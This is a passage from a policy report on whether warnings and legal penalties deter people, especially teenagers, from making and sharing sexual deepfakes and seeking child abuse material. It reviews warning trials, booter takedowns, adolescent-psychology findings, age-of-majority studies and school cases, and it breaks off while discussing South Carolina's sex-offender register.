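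These are large effects for a single short message. The men didn't know they were being studied, and each saw a randomly chosen page, so the results are much more convincing than a survey about what might have stopped people. Neither version of the second trial's warning mentioned the length of a sentence.

It is less clear why the warnings worked. Prichard and colleagues think the warnings made the men see the site as riskier. But a warning page also delays people and requires another click, and some would give up at any extra page, whatever it said. Six of the 102 men in the group without a warning never reached the entrance page, perhaps because it loaded slowly. The study could have measured how much of the effect came from the warnings' wording by showing another group a neutral page.

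The warning may also have worked by teaching the men a law they didn't know. If it worked mainly through fear of arrest, the animated arrest should have helped noticeably, although the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

The trial has other limits. It counted attempts to enter the site, and many of these men may have been curious about the pornography without intending to upload anything. The researchers couldn't see whether a man who turned back went to another site or returned a week later. They also didn't recruit anyone under 18, for legal and ethical reasons.

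### Warnings on Pornhub and Google

Larger websites have shown warnings to people who search for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) studied Pornhub's British users. From February 2021, anyone who entered a search term that the company associated with CSAM saw a warning. In March 2022, the site added a simple chatbot called reThink, which told users that the material was illegal and offered them a confidential helpline.

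Of almost 2.2 million sessions with at least one warning, about 82% had only one. Scanlan and colleagues had no data from before the warnings began, so we can't tell how many of these users stopped because of the warning and how many would have searched only once anyway. They also counted browser sessions instead of people, so someone who returned in a private browsing window could be counted as a new session and appear to have stopped.

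The chatbot's effect is easier to assess because the company switched it off for about a month. In July 2021, before the chatbot existed, 0.101% of searches triggered a warning. The share was 0.080% in July 2022, with the chatbot running, and 0.088% in July 2023, when it was off. The chatbot may therefore have reduced these searches slightly. But the months compared are a year apart, and the company had reworded the warning twice shortly before switching the chatbot off. Once the chatbot returned, the rate was not significantly different from the rate when the site had used the warning alone.

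Google has shown a notice above the results of searches for child sexual abuse material since 2013. In February 2025, it changed the text in several countries. The old notice mainly explained how to report the material, while the new one emphasised the consequences of looking for it and linked to therapeutic services. In *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026) compared about 697,000 search sessions in nine of these countries with 372,000 in five countries that had no notice.

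The new wording reduced the share of sessions with a further search for CSAM by 3.8 percentage points, compared with what the researchers would have expected under the old wording. In European countries alone, the reduction was 5.6 points. The researchers didn't compare showing a notice with showing none, so the full effect of a notice could be larger. The comparison they did make is imperfect, partly because the arrest of a well-known Danish businessman led many people in Denmark to search for news about the case. Several of the researchers, including the two lead authors, work for Google.

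Very few people accept the help offered. Pornhub's chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times but led to only 490 visits to the helpline's website, and 0.73% of the Google sessions included a click on a link to help. Safe Online (2026), which funds research on child protection, notes that most existing evidence is about stopping searches in the moment rather than getting people to seek professional help.

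A 2025 experiment on a dark-web search engine, described in Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways*, tested whether warnings led users towards help. The search engine blocked more than 3 million CSAM-related searches in 140 days and showed users one of several warnings or a neutral message, assigned partly at random. Every warning led more people to click through to a self-help programme than the neutral message did, and Protect Children found that a message about the harm to victims or others worked best. Because the comparison group also saw a message, delay can't explain the difference. But clicking a link for help doesn't show that someone stopped searching.

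### Search adverts, arrests and site seizures

Researchers have compared warnings with ordinary law enforcement for another online offence that attracts young people, denial-of-service attacks bought through "booter" websites. For a fee, these sites flood an internet connection with traffic until it stops working. A month of attacks typically costs $10 to $20, and many of the targets are people playing online games. Like nudify apps, booters let people without technical skill commit an offence cheaply. The booter operators whom researchers questioned in 2014 were not worried about the police.

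In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues counted attacks each week from June 2016 to April 2019 through decoy computers that booters unknowingly used. They modelled the long-term trend and the seasonal pattern, since attacks rise in the school holidays, then looked for periods when attacks fell well below the expected number.

| Event | Change in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
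| A large hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing of a British teenager linked to the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police shut down the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack software, and other actions, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web domains and arrests three operators, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

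Other well-publicised sentences had no clear effect, including a two-year term for a 19-year-old British booter operator in April 2017. Collier and colleagues conclude that court cases had no consistent effect, while the effects of broad market disruption lasted longest. They found the drops in the data first and then matched them to events, so some matches could be coincidences.

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning young people in the UK who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks had been growing in both Britain and the United States during 2017. On an index that starts at 100 in each country, the slope was 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States. During the campaign, the American slope rose to 6.8, while the British slope fell to −0.1, so attacks there stopped growing.

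This is encouraging, because the adverts reached people just as they were looking for a way to offend, and nobody had to go to prison. But it was one campaign in one country, with one main comparison. The vDOS sentencing took place in Britain just before the campaign began, and Webstresser was shut down in the middle of it. Collier and colleagues also knew where the victims were, not the attackers, and had to assume that most people attack others in their own country. British attacks stayed flat until August 2018, then jumped and began to grow again. If the adverts were responsible, the police would probably have to keep running them, partly because more teenagers become old enough to be interested every year.

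Enforcement can also provoke people. After Dutch police led the Webstresser operation, attacks on targets in the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks, probably in revenge.

A campaign can succeed without deterring the most committed offenders. *Taking Down Booters* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2025) argues that it would be a win if booter services stopped being easy tools for teenagers and gamers and served only more committed criminals. The same reasoning applies to deepfakes, where a warning could put off a curious 14-year-old even if it has no effect on a man with hundreds of albums.

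### Warnings for people about to make a deepfake

No trial has yet shown whether warnings stop people from making sexual deepfakes. Warnings could be tested in the app stores, search engines and social media where young makers told Thorn they had found the software. An advert or notice there could reach a boy before he uploads a photograph, but it would miss anyone who already has an app or gets a link from a friend.

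*Think Twice Before You Search*, by Nagaraj Rao and Thakur, examines how to design warnings for people who search for intimate images shared without consent, including AI-made ones. Pornhub's owner already shows warnings for some of these searches. But these warnings are for people who want to look at images, and someone who wants to make one may use different search terms and respond differently.

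Teenagers may also be harder to convince than adults. Prichard and colleagues describe an earlier study in which adolescents thought a warning that "police may be called" would be less effective than adults did, possibly because they didn't believe it. The warning was about legal pornography, so the adolescents had good reason to doubt it. Prichard and colleagues expect 15- to 17-year-olds to find a plain statement of the law more believable, but haven't tested this.

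A warning that quotes the maximum sentence might not convince teenagers, because few will know anyone who received it. It might be more convincing to tell pupils that making a sexual deepfake is a crime, where it is one, and that classmates often know who made it. A school should first check the claim about classmates against its own cases, since pupils will soon notice if it isn't true.

Frightening messages may also do harm. Franks told Mithani that shaming and scaring pupils about common behaviour such as sexting doesn't prevent abuse, and can discourage them from asking adults for help when someone exploits them. If a warning about deepfakes had that effect, fewer victims would report, and offenders' actual chance of being caught would fall.

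Police or a search company could test a deepfake warning at little cost by showing it in some randomly chosen towns and not in others. Researchers could quickly tell from visits to nudify sites whether the warning turned people away. They would also need anonymous surveys or school reports from the same towns several months later to find out whether those people had gone elsewhere.

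## How adolescents respond to the threat of punishment

Most research on deterrence is about adults, but many of the people deepfake laws threaten are teenagers. A threat can deter teenagers only if they think about consequences, and the choice of threat matters if they think about some consequences more than others, or only in some situations. Psychologists have studied this with experiments, while economists have looked at how young people behave when they reach an age at which the penalty for the same crime rises sharply.

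### Reward-seeking matures before self-control

The most influential explanation of teenage risk-taking is the dual-systems model, which holds that two brain systems develop on different timetables (Strang, Chein and Steinberg, 2013, *The value of the dual systems model of adolescent risk-taking*). The first responds to rewards and emotions and is especially sensitive during adolescence. It lies mainly in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The second controls impulses and matures more slowly. It depends mainly on outer parts of the prefrontal cortex and a few connected regions. According to the model, a 15-year-old therefore feels the pull of a reward strongly but is not yet good at resisting it.

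In the deterrence model, this would increase the benefit of an offence and reduce the weight a boy gives to the punishment. He may still be able to reason about punishment. *Adolescents' cognitive capacity reaches adult levels prior to their psychosocial maturity* (Icenogle et al., 2019) reports tests of 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. Cognitive capacity, which people use for deliberate reasoning, reached adult levels at around 16, but psychosocial maturity, which includes self-restraint, did not until after 18.

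Icenogle and colleagues conclude that a 16-year-old may be able to weigh a decision when calm, but that even young adults may decide badly when excited or upset. Psychologists call these "cold" and "hot" conditions. A 13-year-old is at a disadvantage in both.

Younger teenagers also care less about the future. In *Age Differences in Future Orientation and Delay Discounting*, Steinberg and colleagues (2009) asked 935 people aged 10 to 30 to choose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. Participants under 16 were more willing than older ones to take the smaller sum.

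Suppose a 14-year-old's yearly discount factor is 0.5, instead of the 0.7 in the earlier examples. A four-year sentence then weighs only 25% more than a two-year one, compared with 49% more at 0.7. A seven-year sentence weighs 32% more than the two-year one, compared with 80% more at 0.7. The 0.5 is invented, and people may not discount years in custody as they discount money. But if younger teenagers are less patient than adults, longer sentences add even less deterrence for them.

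### Friends in the room

Teenagers often take risks in groups, but this may be because risk-takers choose each other as friends, not because the group influences them. To address this problem, Gardner and Steinberg (2005), in *Peer influence on risk taking, risk preference, and risky decision making*, randomly assigned 306 people in three age groups (13 to 16, 18 to 22, and 24 or over) to do risk-taking tasks either alone or with two others of the same age.

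*The Teenage Brain*, a review from Steinberg's laboratory, describes one task, a driving game in which players had to move a car as far as possible without crashing into a wall that could appear on the road. With peers present, the youngest group took about twice as many risks as they did alone. The 18- to 22-year-olds took about 50% more, and peers made no difference to how many risks the adults took. People in groups also focused more on the benefits of risky behaviour than on its costs.

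The doubling is a rough estimate, because each age group had only about 50 people playing alone and 50 playing with peers. Crashing a car in a game is also very different from facing a parent or a police officer. But later experiments have usually also found that peers increase risk-taking among teenagers and people in their early twenties but not among older adults. In some of them, there were no real peers, and participants only believed that someone was watching. That is relevant to a group chat, where a boy's friends are not in the room with him.

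Other people's opinions can also change how large a risk seems. In *Social Influence on Risk Perception During Adolescence*, 563 people rated how risky everyday situations were, saw ratings that supposedly came from teenagers or adults, and then rated the situations again. All age groups changed their ratings towards the ones they had seen, and younger people changed theirs more. A boy whose uninformed friends say that nobody gets into trouble for fake nudes may therefore lower his own estimate of the risk, just as he might if they were well informed.

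### Children take risks too

If the dual-systems model is right, risk-taking should peak in adolescence, because younger children don't yet have such a strong drive for rewards. Ivy Defoe and colleagues tested this in a 2015 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many earlier studies. According to *Heightened adolescent risk taking*, a review that builds on the meta-analysis, adolescents took more risks in the laboratory than adults but no more than children. They took fewer risks than children on tasks that let people opt out of the risk.

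Outside the laboratory, however, binge drinking, drug use and crime peak in late adolescence or early adulthood, as Blankenstein points out. Opportunity could explain why this differs from the laboratory results. A nine-year-old may be just as willing to take a risk as a 16-year-old, but has less money, more supervision and no car. Using a nudify app doesn't require money, a car or freedom from supervision, so children below the usual age for risky behaviour may use one as soon as they have a phone.

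The model has also done poorly when researchers followed the same people as they grew up. *On Imbalance of Impulse Control and Sensation Seeking and Adolescent Risk* describes three common patterns of development, two of which partly matched the model's predictions and none of which matched fully. In Thorn's latest survey, only 2% of teenagers said they had made a deepfake nude, so general features of teenage brains don't explain why some teenagers make these images and others don't.

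These objections concern why adolescents take risks, so they don't affect Gardner and Steinberg's finding that company makes a difference. They also give some grounds for optimism, since teenagers who have an easy way out often take it. The meta-analysis suggests that a threat is least likely to work when adolescents can see the outcome of a risk immediately. They were especially keen to take risks in that situation, according to Scientific American's *Teenagers are no more risk taking than children*.

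### Alone with the app, and in the group chat

Making a deepfake and sharing it are separate decisions, and a boy may make them in very different conditions. He will often be alone when he makes the deepfake, and he has to find a service, choose a photograph and upload it, so he can stop at any point. These conditions are closer to the cold conditions in which a 16-year-old reasons about as well as an adult. The match isn't exact, because the image appears within minutes and he may be sexually aroused while he waits.

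When a teenage boy shares a deepfake in a group chat, his friends see it and react within seconds. One of them may have dared him to send it, and sending it takes one tap. The peer experiments studied adolescents in these emotionally charged, or "hot", conditions, although none of the experiments involved a group chat.

The threat of punishment is therefore easiest to ignore when the boy is most likely to be caught. If he keeps the image to himself, he has time to think about the risk of being caught, but that risk is close to zero. Sharing the image raises it to perhaps 22%, but his friends' reactions then distract him from the risk.

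The boy in the earlier example gained 4 points from the offence. If caught, he would lose 60 points through trouble at home and school and 20 through trouble with the law. The table, again using invented numbers, shows how likely he must think he is to be caught before he is deterred.

| Situation | Chance of capture that would stop him |
|---|---|
| Alone, with the existing legal penalty | 5% |
| In a group chat, where his friends' laughter doubles the benefit | 10% |
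| Same, and he gives every cost half its usual weight | 20% |
| Same, with a legal penalty twice as heavy | 16% |
| Same, with no legal penalty | 27% |

In this example, his friends quadruple the risk of being caught needed to stop him, to 20%. That is just below the 22% estimated earlier, so he would hold back if he knew the odds, but not if there were no legal penalty. The law can change a decision in this way, but only for a boy who already thinks his chance of being caught is about one in five. If he thinks it is 1%, he shares the image in every row.

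Timing matters for the same reason. Schools usually explain their rules in a calm classroom, where pupils may sincerely agree that sharing such an image would be stupid, but they have to remember this later, in an excited group. The lesson may do more to stop a pupil who is considering making an image at home, or to persuade someone in the group to object.

### Young offenders adjust their estimates

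Teenagers who break the law revise their view of the risk of punishment. Much of the evidence comes from Pathways to Desistance, a study that followed 1,354 young offenders in Philadelphia and Phoenix for seven years. Most were felony offenders, according to OJJDP, the US Justice Department's office for juvenile justice, so they had far more experience with the police than a typical boy who uses a nudify app.

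Shamena Anwar and Thomas Loughran used these interviews to study how an arrest changes a young person's perceived risk of being caught. *On Deterrence*, by Schubert and Mulvey, reports that each arrest raised it by about 5% on average. If this is a relative increase, someone who had put the risk at 20% would now put it at 21%. Even if it means five percentage points, the new estimate would be only 25%. Offences that went undetected lowered the estimate.

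A pupil who shares a deepfake has a 78% chance of getting away with it on the earlier middle estimate, and an anonymous poster almost always does. Most offenders will therefore probably feel safer the next time.

Schubert and Mulvey add that people with a lot of criminal experience eventually became so sure of their estimates of the risk of arrest that a new arrest no longer changed them. This suggests that a boy will learn more from a response to his first or second image than from the same response to his twentieth. An arrest also changed the perceived risk only for the same type of crime. The study compared violence with crimes committed for money, so it doesn't show where a sexual image would fit, but a boy once caught shoplifting may have learned nothing about his risk of being caught using a nudify app.

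In *Can Rational Choice Be Considered A General Theory Of Crime?*, Loughran and colleagues (2016) used repeated interviews with the Pathways participants to test whether such beliefs affect behaviour. Young people offended less when they saw greater drawbacks to crime and more when they saw greater rewards. Besides money, the rewards included the thrill and the approval of friends, which most research on deterrence ignores.

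This is good evidence that even serious young offenders respond to incentives, but it does not come from an experiment. Someone who has decided to give up crime may start to describe it as risky and unrewarding, which would produce the same association. The result also suggests an alternative to punishment. A boy who makes a deepfake because he expects his friends to laugh will have less reason to do it if he expects them to be disgusted.

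Ordinary pupils seem to know little about their risk of being punished at school. *Using risk of crime detection to study change in mechanisms of decision making* cites two studies of American schools in which children's perceived risk of punishment was only slightly related to the real risk. A school that deals firmly with every deepfake therefore needs to tell pupils that it does. Confidentiality makes that difficult, but a head teacher can tell pupils how many cases the school has dealt with and what happened, without naming anyone.

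### Crime at the age of adulthood

This evidence concerns the certainty of punishment and provides little information about the effect of heavier penalties. To study severity, economists have used the fact that American adult courts punish more harshly than juvenile courts. Each state sets an age of criminal majority, usually 18, at which offenders move from the juvenile system to the adult one. If severity deters young people, they should commit fewer crimes once they reach that age.

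Steven Levitt found that adolescents did respond to the threat of punishment. He compared US states between 1978 and 1993, when punishment became lighter for juveniles and heavier for adults. In the states whose juvenile courts were most lenient compared with their adult courts, violent crime fell by nearly 4% as people reached the age of majority, according to NBER's *Juvenile Crime Rates are Related to Punishment* (1998). In states that were relatively harsh on juveniles, it rose by 23%. Levitt calculated that changes in punishment could explain 60% of the difference in growth between juvenile and adult violent crime.

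This implies an elasticity of about −0.4 for violent crime, which is large for a study of severity. Even Levitt's study, the most favourable to severity, found a much smaller effect on property crime. Its estimates imply that if juvenile punishment had risen by 60% instead of falling by 20%, juvenile property crime would have grown by 2% instead of 7%, an elasticity of about −0.06.

The economists David Lee and Justin McCrary made a more precise comparison in *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*. They followed 64,073 young people in Florida whom police had arrested before age 17, and counted their later arrests for serious crimes week by week. Offenders usually go to juvenile court for crimes committed before their 18th birthday and to adult court for crimes committed from that day on. Little else changes on that birthday, so a sudden drop in arrests at 18 would be a sign of deterrence.

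Penalties rose sharply at age 18. Prosecutors charged about 20% of people arrested just before their 18th birthday as adults, compared with 60% to 70% of those arrested just after it. The share convicted and sent to an adult jail or prison rose from about 3% to 17%. Lee and McCrary estimate that the expected sentence became about 230% longer.

Arrests fell by only 1.8%, which could easily be chance, and the data rule out a fall of 11% or more. Dividing 11% by 230% gives an elasticity no stronger than about −0.05. The limit of −0.13 mentioned earlier comes from the same study, but it is further from zero because Lee and McCrary derived it from a model of how offenders weigh the future. They think the young offenders' short time horizon explains the result.

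Young people may also fail to notice that the penalty has changed. Hjalmarsson's *Crime and Expected Punishment* (2008) found that young people's estimate of their chance of going to jail rose by 5.2 percentage points at the age of majority, which appears to be much less than the real increase. Hjalmarsson found no such change among those arrested before that age, according to *Lowering the minimum age of criminal responsibility* (Damm, Larsen and colleagues, 2017).

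Police had already arrested everyone in the Florida sample at least once. If Hjalmarsson's result also holds for them, many of these young people kept behaving as before because they didn't think anything had changed. Lee and McCrary assumed instead that an early arrest would teach a young person about the adult courts. They cite a 12-year-old, caught stealing from cars, who said the police had told him how the adult courts differ. One boy's account is weaker evidence than Hjalmarsson's survey, so the Florida study can't show how young people would respond to a harsher penalty that they fully understood.

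### Why Levitt found a larger effect

Levitt measured punishment by the number of young people in custody relative to the number of crimes. Like the 1990s studies of prisoner numbers, this measure doesn't separate severity from certainty. In *Juvenile Crime and Anticipated Punishment*, Arora (2018) suspects that Levitt's result partly reflects certainty.

He also used yearly figures, which makes it harder to separate deterrence from incapacitation. Lee and McCrary found that people arrested just after turning 18 committed fewer new offences over the next 30 days than people arrested just before, because more of them were behind bars. Part of any fall in crime during the first year of adulthood could therefore come from incarceration rather than fear of the adult courts.

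The two studies also covered different people. Levitt's figures were for whole age groups, including first-time offenders, while everyone in the Florida study already had a record. People who have rarely offended may be easier to deter. If so, the Florida result understates the effect of severity on a typical schoolboy with a nudify app, who may have no record.

Arora gives another reason why studies of birthdays could miss some deterrence. A boy in a street gang builds skills and contacts that help him commit crimes later. If he knows that adult penalties are coming, those skills and contacts become less valuable, so he may leave the gang at 15 or 16 instead of waiting for the birthday when the penalties start. Crime would then fall gradually before that birthday, with no sudden drop on the day.

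Arora tested this in four north-eastern US states that had raised the age of majority to 18. Arrests of 13- to 16-year-olds rose, even though the law treated them as juveniles both before and after the change. Juvenile arrests for offences linked to gangs, such as robbery, burglary and drug offences, rose by more than 15% of their average level. Arrests of 17-year-olds, whose penalties had become lighter, did not clearly increase. Arora suspects that police recorded fewer of their crimes once they counted as juveniles, which would hide any real increase. In the published version of the paper, Arora (2023) again concludes that raising the age of majority increased juvenile crime.

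Arora's result seriously challenges the claim that severity never deters young people, but it is hard to apply to deepfakes. A boy who fakes a nude of a classmate to amuse his friends isn't investing in a criminal career. Drink-driving and breaking alcohol laws don't require that investment either, and arrests for them did not rise in her data. Anticipated punishment is more likely to matter to a teenager who sells images or runs a group where members trade them.

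### Denmark lowers the age to 14

Young people who make deepfakes are often well below 18, so the more relevant threshold for them is the age of criminal responsibility, below which a child can't be prosecuted. In Denmark, this had been 15 since 1930. On 1 July 2010, a right-wing government lowered it to 14, against the advice of its own commission on youth crime. One supporter told parliament that the change would "force some youths to think twice before committing crime". A new left-wing government raised the age back to 15 on 1 March 2012.

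Before the reform, social workers decided what to do about a 14-year-old who broke the law. During the 20 months the reform lasted, 14-year-olds went through the same courts as adults and could get a criminal record. Police already recorded offences by children too young to be charged as if they had charged them, so researchers could count offences the same way throughout.

Damm, Larsen and colleagues (2025) used these records to follow 162,959 children, taking account of the general decline in youth crime. They found no evidence that the reform made 14-year-olds less likely to offend. Reported crime in this age group increased, most clearly among those who had offended before, but did not change among 13- or 15-year-olds. In the 2017 version of the study, the estimated increase for all 14-year-olds was about 10% and could have been due to chance, but the data ruled out a fall of 10% or more.

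Ignorance of the law is a less convincing explanation in Denmark than in Florida. National newspapers mentioned the age of criminal responsibility more than 300 times in the year before the reform, and Danish pupils learn about it in social studies in the eighth and ninth grades. This evidence is indirect, since it doesn't show what 14-year-olds believed. Police may also have recorded more offences once they could bring charges, which would hide some deterrence. Damm and colleagues looked for signs of this in the figures by age and found none.

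The reform raised the legal penalty (s in the deterrence model) but changed little else. A 14-year-old shoplifter was about as likely to be caught as before, and his parents would have been just as angry. The new penalty was usually mild. In 2011, 71% of convictions of 14-year-olds led to a fine, 18% to a suspended sentence and 2% to custody. Many first-time deepfake offenders would probably face similarly light penalties, so the Danish study is a better guide to their behaviour than research on long prison terms. It suggests that bringing 14-year-olds into the criminal courts would deter few of them.

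The study can't show what a much heavier threat would do. New York came closer to testing that in 1978, when it began to try 13- and 14-year-olds accused of serious crimes as adults, with penalties similar to adults'. As Damm and colleagues recount, Simon Singer and David McDowall found no effect on murders, assaults, rapes or arson by juveniles, although the law may have kept robberies from rising. Japan is an exception, since a study Arora cites found that young people there committed fewer crimes after the country lowered its age of majority.

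Sweden has now partly followed Denmark. On 13 August 2026, its parliament voted to lower the age of criminal responsibility from 15 to 14 for the most serious crimes (Vallentin, *Historisk ændring*, 2026). The government had wanted to lower it to 13 but dropped that plan in June (Reuters, *Sweden drops plan to lower age of criminal responsibility to 13*, 2026). Critics argued that 14-year-olds can't understand the consequences of their actions.

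Icenogle and colleagues' findings partly support the critics, since 14-year-olds do not yet reason as well as adults. But the Pathways results show that young offenders do take account of consequences as they see them. Sweden's change responds to gang violence and will probably affect few deepfake cases, though it gives researchers another chance to measure whether a lower age deters anyone.

### Bullying and sexting

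No study has yet measured how teenagers' expectations of punishment affect whether they make deepfakes. The most similar behaviours researchers have studied are bullying and sexting (sending sexual pictures or messages by phone).

Patchin and Hinduja (2018), in *Deterring Teen Bullying*, asked American middle-school pupils what punishment they would expect from police, their school and their parents if they bullied someone. The threat of punishment from parents and school deterred pupils more than the threat from police. Informal penalties also had the largest effects in Paternoster and Iovanni's older survey. The 2018 study is more relevant to deepfakes because it covered bullying online as well as in person.

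Pupils may have had little reason to fear the police, who rarely deal with bullying. Making or sharing a fake nude is a crime in many places, so a threat to involve the police could be more believable than it would be for bullying. The cause is also uncertain, because parents who punish bullying may differ in other ways from parents who don't. Still, the result is what one would expect if pupils are far more likely to be punished by their parents than by a court.

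*Sexting by High School Students* (Strassberg et al., 2013) surveyed 606 pupils at a private high school in the south-western United States. Nearly 20% had sent a sexually explicit picture of themselves by phone. More than a third of these senders did so despite believing there could be serious legal or other consequences.

This finding shows that knowing about a possible penalty is not enough to stop every teenager. It doesn't prove that legal threats don't work on teenagers, although people sometimes cite it as proof. Pupils who believed that sending a picture could have serious consequences may not have thought those consequences likely. Any pupils the threat deterred would also be among those who never sent a picture, so measuring deterrence would require comparing the beliefs of pupils who sent pictures with the beliefs of those who didn't.

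Sending a picture of oneself is also very different from faking one of somebody else, because the sender usually wants to please a particular person and is the main victim if it goes wrong. Forwarding someone else's picture is closer to deepfake sexual abuse. In the same survey, almost 40% of the pupils had received an explicit picture, and over a quarter of those had forwarded one. That is about one pupil in ten, or five times the share of teenagers who told Thorn they had made a deepfake nude. A threat of punishment aimed only at the boy who makes an image would not cover these pupils, who may not think of forwarding as an offence.

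## What happens to children who are caught

Once an adult knows which pupil made a deepfake, the school decides whether to call the police, prosecutors decide what to charge, and a court decides what to order. On the earlier estimates, only about one in 16 of the pupils whom adults identify faces formal legal action. Mithani found little information about the criminal consequences for young offenders, so most of the evidence comes from news reports, which tend to cover cases with many victims.

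### An anonymous tip in Lancaster

In November 2023, a boy at Lancaster Country Day School, a private school in Pennsylvania, posted a fake nude in a chat room, apparently by mistake. He and another boy, both 14, had been swapping such images in a private chat on the social platform Discord. A pupil who saw the picture deleted it and removed the boy who had posted it from the room. Someone then anonymously named a suspect to the state's school-safety tip line, which passed the tip to the school. According to the Lancaster County District Attorney's Office, the school did not tell the police or the state's child-abuse hotline at the time.

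The boys carried on into 2024. The app made users wait between batches of pictures, so the boys opened several email accounts to avoid the delay. One mother learned of the images when she collected her daughter from school and found her crying. She told the principal that she would call the police if the school didn't, according to The Inquirer's *Two Lancaster students were charged with 59 counts of sexual abuse* (2024). Parents went to the police in May 2024, six months after the tip. Investigators eventually found 347 images and videos and identified 60 victims, all but one under 18.

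In December 2024, prosecutors charged each boy with 59 counts of sexual abuse of children and about 180 other counts. Fifteen months later, both admitted the 59 felonies, a conspiracy charge and a misdemeanour. According to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *2 Teens in Lancaster Co. Juvenile Court Ordered to Serve Probation*, the judge ordered six months' probation, 60 hours of community service, no contact with the victims and $12,000 for the victims' counselling. Scolforo (2026), in *Two private school boys get probation for using AI*, reports that the judge said adults would probably have gone to state prison. If the boys stay out of trouble for two years, the court can erase the case from their records.

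The process took 28 months from the tip. Finding a suspect was easy because the tip had named one. The long delay at the start came from the school and gave the boys time to make more images.

The district attorney decided that the school had broken no law. Pennsylvania's reporting rules covered harm by one child to another only for certain listed offences, which did not include the boys' offences. No public evidence shows that the school kept quiet to spare the boys a felony charge. It may have doubted the rumour or worried about its reputation.

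Pennsylvania's Senate voted unanimously in November 2025 to close this gap (Downard, 2025, *Pa. bill closing ‘gap’ for AI-generated child sexual abuse materials*). Under the bill, school staff would have to report AI-made CSAM even when a child made it. Pennsylvania House Democrats, arguing for a similar bill, cite a 2025 case in Bucks County in which two middle-school boys made such images of 12 girls. Nobody told the police, the images spread to more pupils, and the boys targeted more girls.

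### Probation in Spain, new charges in Canada and the United States

In 2023, parents in Almendralejo, a town in south-west Spain, reported that fake nudes of their daughters were being shared in WhatsApp groups. The following year, a youth court gave 15 schoolboys a year's probation for creating and spreading the images, according to Scottish Legal News' *Spain*. It also ordered them to attend classes on gender equality and the responsible use of technology. Spain refers children under 14 to child protection services instead of prosecuting them. The country's data protection agency later imposed a separate fine. One boy's family paid €1,200, reduced because he had admitted the facts, according to the decision obtained by Ara.

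Two cases from 2026 moved faster at the start because someone at the school acted. In Edmonton, Canada, a teacher told the police in late March after pupils complained, and two 14-year-olds faced charges by mid-June, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Boys charged after exploitative images of girls at Edmonton school* (2026). In Union County, North Carolina, the police officer stationed at a middle school filed the charges after two boys allegedly faked nudes from a softball photograph. Focal News' *Union County Mothers Speak Out After AI-Generated Nude Images of Their Daughters* (2026) put the first hearing in late November.

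| Case | Who brought in the police | Main charge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania: 2 boys | Parents, six months after the school's tip | Making CSAM | Six months' probation, community service, $12,000 |
| Almendralejo, Spain: 15 boys | Parents | Creating child abuse images | A year's probation and classes |
| Edmonton, Canada: 2 boys | A teacher | Making and possessing child sexual exploitation material | Pending in June 2026 |
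| Union County, North Carolina: 2 boys | The school's police officer | Second-degree sexual exploitation of a minor | Pending in November 2026 |

In both finished cases, the court convicted children of serious crimes but kept them at home. Children can still be detained before a verdict. In September 2026, police in Henderson, Kentucky, placed a middle-school pupil facing charges over AI nudes in a juvenile detention centre, according to *Henderson Student Accused Of Creating Nude Images* (Adams, 2026). Such detention is the fastest legal penalty a child can receive, but no court has yet found the child guilty.

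Schools sometimes punish the wrong person. The Louisiana school expelled a girl for fighting, although she and two friends had told the guidance counsellor about the images at about 7 a.m. on the day of the fight, Fortune (2025) reports. A weeks-long investigation later found fake nudes of eight girls and two adults.

### Heavier charges and fewer reports

A parent deciding whether to call the police cannot know that the case will end in probation. The charges are easier to foresee, and they can look frightening. In Illinois in 2024, two minors accused of faking nudes of pupils at one high school faced 34 counts of child pornography between them, according to Shaw Local's *2 minors arrested and charged in AI-generated fake photos* (2024). A victim who wants the pictures gone and the boy to leave her alone may not want him to face such charges, or may fear what his friends will do if her report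 leads to them.

A boy learns nothing from being caught if prosecutors then drop his case. Lindsay Hawthorne of Enough Abuse, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, told Mithani that most prosecutors will do so if the only alternative is a penalty designed for adults.

Between mid-2024 and early 2025, Stanford researchers interviewed 52 people about AI-made CSAM, including teachers, police officers, legislators and victims. One officer said that his county attorney was reluctant to charge minors who distributed nudes. This fits Hawthorne's prediction, but it is one remark, and the attorney may have had other reasons, such as a shortage of staff. The interviews give clearer evidence about schools. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* concludes that schools generally don't discuss nudify apps with pupils and some have mishandled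 incidents. Riana Pfefferkorn, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI (2025) that schools' responses often make things worse for victims.

Friends can keep quiet too. 404 Media describes a boy at Radnor High School in Pennsylvania who spent $250 on an app and allegedly made sexual images of five classmates. When he told friends that he had admitted only to spending the money, one replied that the boy would be dead if his parents knew the rest. According to one of the girls, his friends then denied having seen the images. The friend was worried about the boy's parents, not the police, so a lighter criminal penalty might not have made these witnesses more honest.

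A fairly small drop in reporting would cancel out the effect of a heavier penalty. In the earlier example, the consequences for a boy who was caught came to 60 points at home and school and 20 in court. With a 22% chance of being caught, his expected total was 17.6 points. Doubling the legal penalty raises this to 22. But if the heavier charge also discourages one in five of the people who would have reported him, his chance of being caught falls to 17.6%. The expected total then returns to 17.6 points, because fewer reports also make consequences at home and school less likely.

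No study has measured whether heavy penalties for deepfakes discourage reports, but researchers have examined how prosecutors reacted when another penalty for children became much harsher.

### Lifelong registration in South Carolina

South Carolina began registering people convicted of sex offences, including children, in 1995, and put the register online in 1999. Registration depended only on the offence of conviction and lasted for life, with no exceptions, so a prosecutor who secured a conviction for a sex offence could not keep a 14-year-old off the register.

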